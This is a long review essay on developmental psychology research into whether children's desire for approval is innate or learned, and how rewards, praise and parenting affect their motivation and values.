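
Human babies work for social rewards almost from birth. In one experiment that Dahl and colleagues cite, newborns changed their sucking to hear their mother's voice. In 1959 Harriet Rheingold, Jacob Gewirtz and Helen Ross tested whether babies would vocalise more if an adult responded to their sounds. They studied 21 three-month-olds who lived in an institution. For two days an experimenter leaned over each crib with a blank face and counted the baby's sounds. For the next two days she answered each sound with a smile, a clucking noise and a light touch on the belly, and the babies' rate of vocalising nearly doubled. The rate dropped again when she went back to a blank face.

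The smiles might have excited the babies and made them noisier, regardless of what they had just been doing. Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West tested this possibility in 2003 with 30 eight-month-olds. They asked half of the mothers to smile, move closer and touch their baby as soon as it made a sound. The other mothers did the same things at moments copied from the first group's sessions, so their responses did not depend on what their own baby was doing. Only the babies who received immediate responses began to make more speech-like sounds, and the change lasted after their mothers stopped responding this way.

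These babies were sensitive to other people's responses, but they didn't need to know that people form opinions. They only had to learn that a certain sound brings a smile. Stallworthy, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, define social motivation as a tendency to turn towards people, enjoy their company, seek it out and try to keep it going. A baby can do all four without any idea that someone might think it good or bad. Four-month-olds smile coyly when someone keeps looking at them, but even these smiles don't seem to depend on whether the baby has done anything a person could judge.

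### Toddlers and the toy robot

By the age of two, children often smile and look up at an adult after succeeding at a task, and look away after failing. They might care about the adult's opinion, but a child who fails could feel embarrassed even when alone. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to vary whether anyone is watching.

Botto (2016), in *Infant’s Emerging Sensitivity to Others’ Evaluation*, tested 49 children aged 14 to 24 months. An experimenter showed each child how to make a toy robot twirl and flash with a remote control, then left the remote within reach. She watched with a neutral face for one 30-second period and turned aside to read a magazine for another. The children looked more embarrassed when she was watching.

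Botto also stuck a note on each child's forehead and uncovered a mirror. Psychologists take reaching for the note as a sign that children recognise themselves. The children who reached for it pressed the remote less often when the experimenter was watching, while her attention made no difference to the others. But the children who recognised themselves were also older, so age alone might explain the difference. Botto acknowledged that shyness or uncertainty about what the experimenter wanted might also explain the results.

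A second experiment, with 51 toddlers who averaged about 20 months old, made the adult's wishes clearer. There were now two remotes. For 31 children, the experimenter said "Isn't that great?" after using one remote and "Oh no!" after using the other. For the other 20, she said "Oh wow!" after both. She then either watched without comment or read her magazine. The children who had heard a different comment for each remote used the "great" remote more when she was watching than when she was reading.

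In 2018, Botto and her thesis supervisor, Philippe Rochat, published a larger set of experiments with 144 children in the same age range. According to IOL's *How toddlers change their behaviour to please us*, a news report on the study, toddlers were about twice as likely to use the adult's preferred remote when she was watching. In another experiment, toddlers used the robot an average of 7.7 times when the woman watching them liked it and 5.7 times when she did not.

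If the toddlers had only learned that one remote was bad, they should have avoided it just as much while the experimenter was reading. But they may not have been thinking about her opinion of them. A toddler who has heard "oh no" may expect to hear it again from an adult who is watching, and may choose the other remote to prevent that. Such a toddler wants the adult to be pleased, which is a large part of wanting approval, but does not yet care what the adult thinks when she shows no reaction. IOL reported that children under two have the same "instinct" as adults to make people like them. The evidence does not show that this is an instinct, because a child of 20 months has had plenty of time to learn what pleases adults.

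### Good behaviour in front of others

Botto describes an experiment by Haun and Tomasello in which preschool children had to say which of three tigers was the same size as a fourth. The other children in the group gave a wrong answer. The children tested tended to repeat this answer when they had to answer aloud, but not when they could point to their choice in private. A child who took the group's answer as information about the tigers would have followed it in both cases, so these children were probably conforming to avoid standing out. *Early Reputation Management* reports that three-year-olds were more generous after seeing images of eyes.

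In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) tested stealing and helping in 96 children. Each child had to complete a sheet of stickers. In the stealing task, the child was one sticker short and could take one from a sheet set aside for another child who would come later. In the helping task, the other child's sheet was missing a sticker, and the child could donate a spare one or keep it. Half of the children were alone. For the other half, an unfamiliar child of about six sat nearby as an observer, listening to an audiobook so that the two would not talk.

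Children stole on 24 per cent of trials when alone and 4 per cent when watched. With 24 children in each group and three trials per child, that is about 17 thefts compared with 3. They donated a sticker on 11 per cent of trials when alone and 28 per cent when watched, but this difference was not statistically significant. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that five-year-olds understand the rule against stealing better than the expectation that people should help.

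The researchers ran a similar experiment with 14 chimpanzees, which could pull a rope to move food towards or away from another chimpanzee. The presence of a high-ranking male made almost no difference. The chimpanzees helped on 34 per cent of trials when he was there and 36 per cent when he was not, and stole on 20 per cent when he was there and 23 per cent when he was not. This fits the idea that only humans manage their reputations, but the tasks were not equivalent. A child who stole got the sticker they needed, while a chimpanzee that "stole" only moved the food to where neither animal could reach it. The chimpanzees therefore had little to gain from stealing, so an observer's presence could do little to discourage it.

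Children may also behave well in front of others for reasons other than reputation. Good and Shaw (2022) point out that a child might be less selfish to avoid punishment or get a reward. Engelmann and colleagues used a child as the observer because the children might have expected an adult to punish stealing, but five-year-olds know that other children tell on them.

*The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* describes a guessing game that provides stronger evidence. Five-year-olds who had heard they had a good reputation cheated less, even though nobody was watching and cheating would have helped them win. Concern about reputation can also make children less honest. In another experiment, five-year-olds kept most of their stickers, then told another child they had given away more than they had. Yet *Being honest won't pay* reports that children do not begin to predict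 that other people will lie for this reason until they are about seven. Children may therefore act to protect their reputation about two years before they can explain such behaviour in others.

### Correcting a bad impression

A child who behaves better in front of everyone may just be following a rule such as "be good when people are around". Asaba and Gweon (2022), in *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, tested whether three- and four-year-olds keep track of what a particular person thinks of them. In their first experiment, 70 children played with a toy that the experimenters secretly controlled. One adult watched each child try and fail twice to make it work, then left. Another adult came in and saw the child succeed twice.

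The experimenters asked some children which adult thought the child could work the toy, and 74 per cent correctly chose the one who had seen them succeed. They asked the others which adult they should tell about the child's success, and 69 per cent chose the one who had seen only failures. These children might have wanted to improve that adult's opinion of them, or they might have seen no point in telling the other adult something she already knew.

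The next experiment separated these motives by using two toys and one adult, Anne. Anne saw the child fail with the first toy, then either stayed until the child succeeded with it or left just before. While she was out of the room, the child learned to work the second toy. The experimenter then asked which toy the child wanted to show Anne. Showing her the second toy would have been more informative, since she had never seen it working. Of the children whose success Anne had seen, 28 per cent chose the first toy, compared with 55 per cent of those whose success she had missed. A repeat with 100 three- and four-year-olds gave almost the same results, 29 and 54 per cent.

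The children could expect praise for working either toy, so a learned link between success and praise can't easily explain why they chose the one Anne had seen them fail with. A learning theorist could reply that children have learned that adults are most impressed when a child finally manages something difficult. Even if that is true, the child would still have to remember which failure Anne had seen and realise that she didn't know about the later success. The experiment is therefore good evidence that children this young can think about another person's opinion of them, but it doesn't show why they want that opinion to be favourable.

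The evidence that children want others' opinions of them to be favourable, and not just accurate, is weaker. In the last experiment, 64 children each made a drawing and then learned that Anne had mistaken another child's drawing for theirs. Children who only wanted Anne's opinion to be accurate should have been equally keen to draw with her whether the other drawing was better or worse than their own. When it was worse, 42 per cent chose to draw with Anne instead of playing with blocks, compared with 25 per cent when it was better. The difference was not statistically significant. It became significant after Asaba and Gweon excluded children whose own drawings were too good or too bad for the comparison to work, but they had not planned this exclusion and advise caution.

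Children seem to start worrying about other people's opinions of them after they start wanting to impress people. Adults tend to think they like a new acquaintance more than the acquaintance likes them. In *The Development of the Liking Gap*, Wolf, Nafe and Tomasello (2021) looked for this pattern in 241 American children and found it only in those older than five, so four-year-olds may want to impress someone and still assume that most people like them.

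### Do babies already prefer helpers?

Some psychologists think babies can judge people long before they can talk. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet show in which a wooden circle with large eyes repeatedly failed to climb a hill. One shape then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When an experimenter offered the babies both shapes, 12 of 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies had no preference when the shapes pushed a circle that had no eyes and never moved by itself, so they were not simply choosing upward movement. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the capacity to judge individuals by how they treat others is "universal and unlearned".

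Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. They suspected that babies liked whichever shape they had seen just before the bouncing, and tested this with 48 ten-month-olds in three groups. When the climber bounced at the top, 12 of 16 babies chose the helper, and when it bounced at the bottom, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the babies split evenly.

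Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that Scarf's climber did not keep its eyes on the top of the hill, so babies may not have understood what it wanted. She showed 24 babies her own team's videos and another 24 Scarf's. In both sets, the climber bounced only after being helped, so bouncing alone can't explain why 20 of 24 babies chose the helper after her team's videos and 9 of 24 did after Scarf's.

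Other laboratories have often failed to find any preference for helpers. In Hamlin's work, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the helper after watching a show about a puppet trying to open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, ran two experiments with the same show, and 15 of 24 infants chose the helper in one and 12 of 24 in the other. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animations from Hamlin's laboratory and followed her advice on procedure. In their study, 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, compared with 23 of 32 when Hamlin's laboratory used the same animations.

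If about 93 per cent of infants preferred helpers, an estimate based on the 2007 figures, an even split among 32 would be almost impossible. But if the true figure were 60 per cent, 16 or fewer of the 32 would choose the helper about one time in six. The result is therefore strong evidence against a large preference but only slight evidence against a small one. Schlingloff and colleagues also cite an analysis of 26 studies that found an overall preference for helpers, though the effects were larger in work by Hamlin and her collaborators than in other laboratories.

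The largest test came from the ManyBabies consortium. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed results from 567 babies aged about five to ten months. Of those who saw the climber helped and hindered, 49 per cent chose the helper. A sample of that size should have been able to detect a preference of even 60 per cent. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews the consortium's first decade, warns that larger samples alone can't fix the limits of current methods. A single reach may be a poor measure of what a baby likes.

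Over video calls, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 babies a bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always returned the ball, and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits then appeared on the screen, 22 of the 24 babies looked longer at the helper, for about 10 seconds on average compared with 6.6 for the hinderer. The preference was much less clear when one rabbit acted out of character once in five times, with only 27 of 48 babies looking longer at the more helpful rabbit. A further experiment found no preference when the uncharacteristic act came first.

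These results can both hold if older babies notice who helps but do not reliably reach for that character. But the looking study was small and Hamlin co-wrote it, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Babies may also look longer at something without liking it more. For now, the claim that six-month-olds strongly prefer helpers looks doubtful. Even a strong preference would show only that babies judge others. To care about being judged, a child must also realise that other people are judging them.

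### What an early start can prove

Theorists who think the desire for approval is inborn often point to how early it appears. The earliest known age has fallen as researchers have found tests that depend less on language. Interviews suggested that children begin to worry about their reputation at about eight, sticker games suggested five, and the toy robot experiment suggested around two. Each figure is therefore the latest age at which the concern could have begun, and better methods may lower the estimate again.

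Toddlers' concern with how they are judged is evidence against the theory that people want approval only because they have worked out what a good reputation will bring. A toddler choosing between two remotes is unlikely to be planning for future trust and favours. The robot experiments also make it unlikely that children first learn to care about approval at school.

Early onset is much weaker evidence against learning in general. Under the prediction-error rule, even with a learning rate of 0.01, a smile would reach 90 per cent of its maximum value after about 230 pairings with something the baby already enjoys. At ten pairings a day, that would take just over three weeks. A 20-month-old has lived for about 600 days and so has had plenty of time to learn that life goes better when adults are pleased. Newborns have had far less time, but the evidence from them is about voices, not approval.

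If children began to care how they are judged only at a later age, that would not show that they had learned to want approval. Puberty, for example, starts years after birth and is not learned. A child might also be born wanting approval but be unable to act on that desire in some situations until they can reason about what others think of them. Engelmann and colleagues chose five-year-olds partly because earlier research had found that this kind of reasoning first appears at about that age.

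Differences between children may be more informative than the average age of onset. Botto describes research in which typically developing children did better on tests of understanding other minds when an experimenter was present than when they worked alone at a computer, while autistic children did equally well either way. Stallworthy and colleagues note that autism is highly heritable, so genes may influence how much an audience matters to a child. Genes could still do this through learning, because a baby who enjoys faces less has fewer chances to discover which actions please people.

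Stallworthy and colleagues also followed 741 infants, many of whom had an autistic older sibling. Babies whose social motivation grew more between 6 and 12 months, according to their parents, later did more to draw other people's attention to things. This fits the idea that babies are born interested in people and build on that interest through experience. But the study was correlational and did not measure concern about approval.

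A more direct test would compare toddlers whose carers differ greatly in how often they show pleasure or displeasure. If toddlers who had seen little of either adjusted their play for a watching adult as early and as much as the others, it would be hard to argue that they had learned to want approval from its consequences. If they adjusted it later or less, learning would be more plausible, though parents who rarely show approval might also have passed on genes that make their children care less about it.

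## Experiments that reward and praise children

Researchers can't raise toddlers with hardly any approval for an experiment, but they can leave a child alone for 20 minutes, promise a prize to one group and not another, or praise two children in different words. They have used such experiments to test whether rewards and praise create lasting values, improve behaviour only while they continue, or mainly show children what adults want. In the simplest reward model, smiles, stickers and certificates differ only in how much reward they provide, and each makes a child more likely to repeat what they did just before it. Several results are hard to explain with this model.

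### Approval after time alone

Gewirtz and Baer (1958), in *The effect of brief social deprivation on behaviors for a social reinforcer*, tested whether approval is a stronger reward for a child who has been alone, as food is for an animal that hasn't eaten. Grimes (1971), in *Social Reinforcer Effectiveness Under Isolation and Task Reversal Conditions in Elementary School*, describes the experiment and the work that followed it. Children aged four and five sorted marbles and could respond in either of two ways. An adult expressed approval whenever a child made the response that child had at first made less often. Children who had just spent 20 minutes alone shifted further towards that response than children who had not. In a follow-up, Gewirtz and Baer added a group who first received plenty of approval while drawing and cutting paper. Approval had the least effect on this group and the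 most on the isolated children.

Gewirtz and Baer explained their results by a social drive that builds up when a child is alone and weakens when the child gets approval. Other psychologists suspected that waiting alone in a strange room had just made the children tense or alert. Richard Walters and Edward Ray made the wait more worrying for some children than for others, and concluded that anxiety mattered more than isolation.

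If isolation only made children more alert, it should help them learn from any reward. Dorwart, Ezerman and colleagues (1963) tested this in *The Effect of Brief Social Deprivation on Social and Nonsocial Reinforcement*. They had 49 first-grade boys learn which of two events happened more often, after spending time either alone or in company, and gave them either a social or a non-social reward for correct guesses. Only the boys who had been alone and then received a social reward chose the more common event at least as often as it occurred. This suggests that isolation does more than make children alert, but the evidence isn't strong because each group had only about a dozen boys. Anxiety could still explain the result, because a kind word may soothe a worried child in a way that other rewards don't.

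The effect of spending time alone doesn't closely resemble hunger. Grimes reports that Michael Lewis found an effect after 3 minutes and after 12, but not after 6 or 9. A drive that builds up over time should not disappear in between. In another experiment, children learned better from approval after an unpleasant encounter with an adult than after a pleasant one, although neither group had been alone.

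If children have a general hunger for approval, it also shouldn't matter who satisfies it. In *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"*, an experimenter said "good" to 40 third-graders either twice or 16 times during a ten-minute task. The children then took a learning test in which either the same person or a stranger said "good" after correct answers. The word was less effective for children who had already heard it 16 times, but only when the same person said it. One explanation is that the word had become less informative, because these children may have concluded that the experimenter said it whatever anyone did. They had no reason to think this of a stranger.

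A reward model can accommodate most of these results if the value of approval depends on the child's state and on who gives it. The results provide little evidence about whether approval is an innate or an acquired reward. If approval had gained its value only through food, twenty minutes alone should not have made it more effective, because that doesn't make a child much hungrier. But time alone could have made approval more effective if approval had also accompanied comfort and company, or if children want approval from birth.

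### Promised awards for drawing

The isolation experiments measured what children did while they were still receiving approval. To find out whether a reward has a lasting effect, an experimenter has to stop giving it and observe the children again later. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett did this in 1973 with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens.

Each child drew for a few minutes in a separate room. One group knew in advance that they would get a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. A second group received the same certificate as a surprise afterward, and a third group neither expected nor received anything. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out in the classroom during free play, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of their time the children spent drawing.

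| Group | Children | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 18 | 8.6% |
| Surprised with a certificate | 18 | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 15 | 16.7% |

The children who had drawn for a promised certificate now drew about half as much as the others. Psychologists call this the undermining effect.

Under the prediction-error rule, the group promised a certificate should have drawn at least as much as the group that got nothing. Suppose a drawing session is worth 0.5 in enjoyment and a certificate adds 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, one session with a certificate raises the value of drawing from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.7. Once the certificates stop, the value sinks back towards 0.5 but never drops below it. Rigoli's 2025 account of acquired rewards has the same difficulty, since pairing drawing with a certificate ought to have made drawing more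 desirable in itself. The habit process that Collins proposed in 2025 does not explain the difference between the groups either, because all three had practised drawing.

Both certificate groups received the same thing, so the promise must have caused the difference. Lepper and his colleagues thought that children work out why they do things partly by looking at the circumstances. In their view, a child who has drawn to get a certificate concludes that the purpose of drawing is to get certificates, and sees less point in drawing without one. They called this overjustification, because the child already had a good enough reason to draw before the adult supplied another.

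Alternatively, the child may take the promise of a reward as a sign that the activity is dull, since adults seldom offer prizes for things children already like doing. Suppose a girl has noticed that adults promise prizes for six in ten dull activities but only two in ten enjoyable ones. If she was 90 per cent sure that drawing was enjoyable, the promise should reduce her confidence to (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 75 per cent. A surprise certificate gives no such hint, because she drew without being promised anything. In 2003 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole worked out a more general theory in which offering someone a reward can reveal that the person offering it expects them to be reluctant.

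A reward theorist could argue that the children who had been promised certificates were disappointed to find none in the classroom. That is plausible on the same afternoon but less convincing after a week or more, and the children who had received certificates as a surprise had the same reason to be disappointed.

### The dispute over the averages

More than a hundred experiments on the undermining effect followed, and by the 1990s researchers disagreed about what they showed. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results in a meta-analysis and concluded that rewards did not, overall, reduce people's interest in an activity. They wrote that teachers had "no reason to resist" incentive systems in the classroom. Three commentaries criticised their methods, and Cameron and Pierce replied that a serious criticism would have to include a new analysis of the data.

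Deci and Ryan, whose theory Cameron and Pierce had recommended abandoning, produced a meta-analysis with Richard Koestner. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) covers 128 experiments. Its effect sizes are the differences, in standard deviations, between rewarded and unrewarded people after the rewards had ended. An effect of −0.40 means that about 66 per cent of unrewarded people would spend more free time on the activity than the average rewarded person.

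| Reward | Free time spent on the activity afterwards | Interest people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Promised for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Promised for finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Promised for doing the task well | −0.28 | No significant effect |
| Praise and other positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Unexpected prizes had no reliable effect, as in the drawing experiment. Prizes tended to harm children's motivation more than college students', and praise helped children less. Measured by how much free time people spent on the activity, praise had an effect size of 0.43 among students but only 0.11 among children, which was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore supports the common advice to replace stickers with praise more as a way to avoid harm than as a way to make children keener.

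The two analyses differ mainly in what they include. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) object that Cameron and Pierce mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, compared some rewarded groups with unsuitable control groups, and included measurements taken while people could still earn the reward. Cameron and Pierce also discarded about 20 per cent of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4 per cent in the new analysis. Measuring interest while the reward is still on offer is a serious mistake, because people may be working for the reward rather than for pleasure. Whether to include boring tasks depends more on the question being asked. A reward can't take away an interest that a child never had, so experiments on enjoyable puzzles offer little guidance to a teacher deciding whether to give stickers for learning multiplication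 tables.

Deci and colleagues counted studies that reported too little information as showing no effect, which will have pulled their averages towards zero. But many of the experiments were small, and researchers at the time did not register their plans in advance, so studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would have made the averages too large. It is reasonable to believe that promised prizes can reduce children's interest in things they already enjoy, but the size of the effect is less certain.

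According to Deci and Ryan's theory, a reward can increase people's interest by showing them that they are competent, or reduce it by making them feel controlled. A prize for excellent work does some of both, which would explain why its average effect is smaller than that of a prize for taking part. Richard Ryan and colleagues found in 1983 that the same reward for good performance reduced interest more when the experimenter delivered it in a controlling way. Even praise can reduce interest if a teacher uses it to pressure pupils.

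The theory is hard to refute because almost any reward both informs and controls, so a researcher who saw interest fall could always say that the controlling aspect had outweighed the informing one. It is easier to test when an experimenter deliberately varies one aspect, as Ryan did. Whichever theory is right, these results are hard for the simple reward model to explain, because it can represent the size of a prize but not how the child understands it.

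### Paying children to help and share

Helping and sharing are closer than drawing to what people usually mean by values. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had 20-month-olds help an adult who could not reach an object. Some children then received a toy cube for making a pleasant jingling noise, some received praise, and the rest got no particular reaction. When the adult later needed help again and offered nothing, the children who had received cubes helped less than the others. Those who had been praised helped about as much as those who had got no particular reaction. Julia Ulber and colleagues similarly found that material rewards for sharing made three-year-olds share less afterwards, and that praise did not make them share more.

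An older experiment by Joseph Guttmann and colleagues seems to contradict this. More four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward or praise. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* (Hao and Du, 2021) reports a similar result with 477 Chinese children aged three to five. An experimenter showed each child a photograph of a sick child in hospital who wanted to play a card game, and a pile of 80 red and green cards that somebody had to sort first. She said that the child could help or play with toys instead. She also told some children that teachers praise those who help, and promised others stickers. Then she left the room for two minutes. Both groups sorted more cards than a control group who heard about neither praise nor stickers.

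Hao and Du explain the conflict by the order of events. The toddlers who received cubes had helped before they knew of any reward, and on this explanation they then concluded that they must have been helping for the reward. The older children heard about the reward in advance, so they had no earlier behaviour to reinterpret. But the children in the drawing experiment also heard about their certificate in advance, and their interest still fell. The explanation also assumes that 20-month-olds think about their own motives, which is doubtful.

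A simpler explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Guttmann's team and Hao and Du counted how much children helped while the reward was still on offer, while Warneken and Ulber counted how much they helped or shared after it had gone. The same child could show both results. Suppose a boy helps on six occasions out of ten without any reward, on nine while he can earn stickers, and on four after the stickers stop. Over ten occasions with stickers, he helps three more times than he otherwise would have. Afterwards he helps two fewer times in every ten, so the gain is gone after 15 more occasions. Whether the stickers increase or reduce his helping overall depends on how long the drop lasts, and none of these experiments followed the children for long enough to measure that.

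Hao and Du expected praise to motivate only the five-year-olds, because earlier research suggested that younger children care little about being watched when they help. But praise had a similar effect at all three ages, which fits the evidence that toddlers already adjust their behaviour to please adults. Telling the children that the sick child was very miserable worked better than praise or stickers. It accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in how many cards they sorted, after allowing for age, compared with about 15 per cent for the promise of praise. The children had never met the sick child and could expect no thanks. A reward theorist would have to say that relieving someone's misery is itself a reward. That may be true, but the model would then have to include rewards that nobody gives the child.

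Telling children that "teachers will praise kids who help" also shows them what teachers want. Telling another group that it is right to help others, with no mention of praise, had almost exactly the same effect. Perhaps the promise of praise worked partly as a reward and partly as a statement of the rule.

### Clever or hard-working

The effect of praise may depend on its wording as well as on how much reward it provides. In 1998 Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck reported six experiments with children aged about nine to twelve. In a typical one, each child solved some puzzles and heard that they had done very well. The experimenter also told some children that they must be smart at these problems and others that they must have worked hard, but told a control group nothing more. All the children then tried a much harder set and heard that they had done badly.

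Before giving the children a hard set of problems, Mueller and Dweck asked what kind they would like next. In one experiment, 67 per cent of those praised for being smart chose problems that would let them look good, compared with 8 per cent of those praised for effort, most of whom preferred problems they could learn from. After failing the hard set, the children praised for being smart enjoyed the puzzles less, were less willing to continue, and did worse on a final set that was no harder than the first. Those praised for effort did better on the final set than on the first. When asked to report their scores anonymously to a pupil at another school, 38 per cent of the children praised for being smart exaggerated, compared with about 13 per cent of the other children.

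Mueller and Dweck proposed that children learn different explanations for success from the two kinds of praise. A child who has been told that a good score proves she is clever has to read a bad score as proof that she is not, while one praised for working hard can respond to failure by working harder.

Later results have been mixed. Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) tested 624 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 in three studies, including close repeats of the original, and found that praise for intelligence did not harm performance after failure. The children's beliefs about whether ability can change were also unrelated to their school grades. This makes the effect on performance doubtful, or at least much less general than many teachers have been told.

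Other research supports the narrower claim that ability praise gives children something to protect. Li Zhao and colleagues (2017) played a guessing game with three- and five-year-olds and asked them not to peek at the cards while the experimenter was away. Children who had been told "you are so smart" peeked more often than those who had been told they did very well this time or who had received no praise. Yet in the reputation experiment on five-year-olds, children who had been told they had a good reputation cheated less. Both groups behaved as if to live up to what they had been told, which meant winning the game for children called smart and following the rules for children told they had a good reputation.

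In the simple model, timing alone determines what a reward is for. In Mueller and Dweck's experiments, praise for cleverness and praise for effort came at the same point, after the same puzzles, so timing cannot distinguish them. A modeller could still enter them as rewards for different things, but would have to decide what each was for on some other basis.

### Praise as a message

Much of this would make sense if children treated praise more as a comment on what they had done than as a reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) separated these two possibilities by using situations in which a learner who wants as much praise as possible will do the wrong thing.

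Imagine a two-year-old whose parents say "well done" each time she puts a brick in the box. Tidying is over when the last brick is in. Each "well done" is worth 1 to her, and praise that comes one step later counts for 0.9 as much. With one brick left, she can put it in, collect 1 and finish. Or she can take a brick out, which earns nothing, and put it back, which earns 1 a step later and is therefore worth 0.9 now. She is then where she started, two steps on, with the same choice again. If she keeps doing this, the value V of her position satisfies

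V = 0.9 + 0.81V, so V = 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.7

which is far more than the 1 she would get for finishing. A child who only wanted praise, and who planned well, would go on taking the brick out and putting it back for as long as her parents kept praising her. To stop her, they would have to scold her by more than 0.71 each time she took a brick out, or make the last brick worth more than 4.7, or stop praising the steps along the way.

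A child who treats praise as a message tries to work out what her parents want. In Ho and colleagues' model, she weighs each possible aim by how likely it was to begin with and how well it predicts the praise and scolding so far. Suppose she assumes that parents praise a right action 90 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time, and starts with even odds on whether they want the bricks in the box or on the floor. After she is praised for putting one brick in the box, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the box, and after a second they are 81 to 1. She has no reason to take a brick out to earn more praise for putting it back, because taking it out would be the wrong action.

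Ho and colleagues wanted to know what kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They asked adults to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without treading on the flowerbeds. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 dogs take a single step and responded to each step with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of the participants gave responses that would let a dog walk in a circle and receive more reward than punishment. Replacing shocks and treats with purely verbal responses made no difference.

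Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, which neither theory predicts. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go.

Teachers might create a loop by accident and remove it when they see a dog exploit it. To test this, a later experiment had 180 people train dogs that actually learned from their responses over ten game days. Some dogs were programmed to maximise reward and others to work out what the teacher wanted. People taught every kind of dog to stay on the path. But the dogs that maximised reward often walked up and down it collecting praise and never went into the house, while the dogs that worked out what the teacher wanted usually completed the task. Teachers did not reduce their praise for the dogs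 that were exploiting it, and gave slightly more to those that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Learners that worked out what the teacher wanted kept their advantage when the experimenters drew them as preschool children instead of dogs.

Perhaps some of these teachers saw the problem but couldn't work out how to fix it. When a dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row, people did gradually reduce their rewards, though not to zero. Still, adults seem to expect learners to understand what they mean. They appear to think of punishment the same way, since *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

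Every learner in these experiments was a computer program, so the results show how adults teach but not how children learn. Real children rarely take bricks out of a box all evening to collect praise, but this doesn't prove that they interpret praise as a message, because moving bricks is also tiring. If each move took effort worth more than about 0.42 to the girl, finishing would be the best choice even for a child who wanted only praise.

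The two kinds of learner should also behave differently after the teacher has gone. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and punishes her for hoarding them. If she shares only to get the praise, she has no reason to share once he has left for good. But if she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she can go on sharing, because she learns nothing new about sharing when the praise stops. This is another possible explanation for why learned values don't fade when childhood rewards end.

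The father's message could change her in two ways. She might conclude that sharing is only a means to something she already wants, such as friends, without knowing how he knows this. Or she might adopt his preference and come to want sharing for itself. Ho and colleagues argue that evolution could have favoured this second response in a social species, because a child benefits from adopting the goals of healthy, successful or trusted adults, and because other people have more reason to trust a child who really likes sharing.

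That argument explains why it might be useful for praise to create a new end, but not how praise does so, since the girl could understand what her father wants without coming to want it herself. The message theory predicts that praise should have a stronger lasting effect than stickers, because "well done" marks sharing as something her father values, while a promised sticker suggests that sharing is a chore he has to reward. Ulber's results with three-year-olds fit half of this prediction. Stickers and similar rewards reduced the children's sharing, but praise didn't change it, perhaps because three-year-olds have already heard that they should share.

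## Studies that follow families over time

The experiments with stickers and praise followed children for weeks at most, but parents reward, scold and comfort a child for years. To study upbringing over that time, researchers film or question the same families repeatedly. A single survey might show that demanding parents have anxious children, but not whether the demands came before the anxiety. Repeated surveys can show which came first, but they rarely prove that one caused the other.

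### Willing and grudging compliance

*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months of age. Each mother brought her child four times to a laboratory room furnished like a living room. She asked the child to put away many toys, and told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach.

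The researchers distinguished two kinds of obedience. In committed compliance, the child seemed to adopt the mother's aim, moving from one pile of toys to the next without a reminder, or looking at the shelf, saying "no touch" and turning away. In situational compliance, the child cooperated half-heartedly, tidying only while the mother kept prompting, or letting go of a forbidden toy but soon hovering near the shelf again.

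The mother then went into the next room. At the two later ages, the child had five minutes alone to finish tidying. At every age, the child also spent eight minutes with the forbidden toys while the mother was away. For one of those minutes, a stranger came in and played with the toys, which probably made them more tempting.

Children found it much easier to leave toys alone than to tidy up. Between 14 and 45 months, committed (willing) compliance with the ban on touching the toys rose from 40 to 85 per cent of the half-minute periods that observers coded, while committed tidying rose only from 14 to 29 per cent. Children who complied willingly with their mothers also tended to keep the rules when alone. Of 24 correlations between committed compliance and rule-keeping alone, 12 were significant. None of the 24 for situational compliance was significantly positive, and two were significantly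 negative. Mothers who used more force had less willing children, but this did not explain the link between willingness and rule-keeping.

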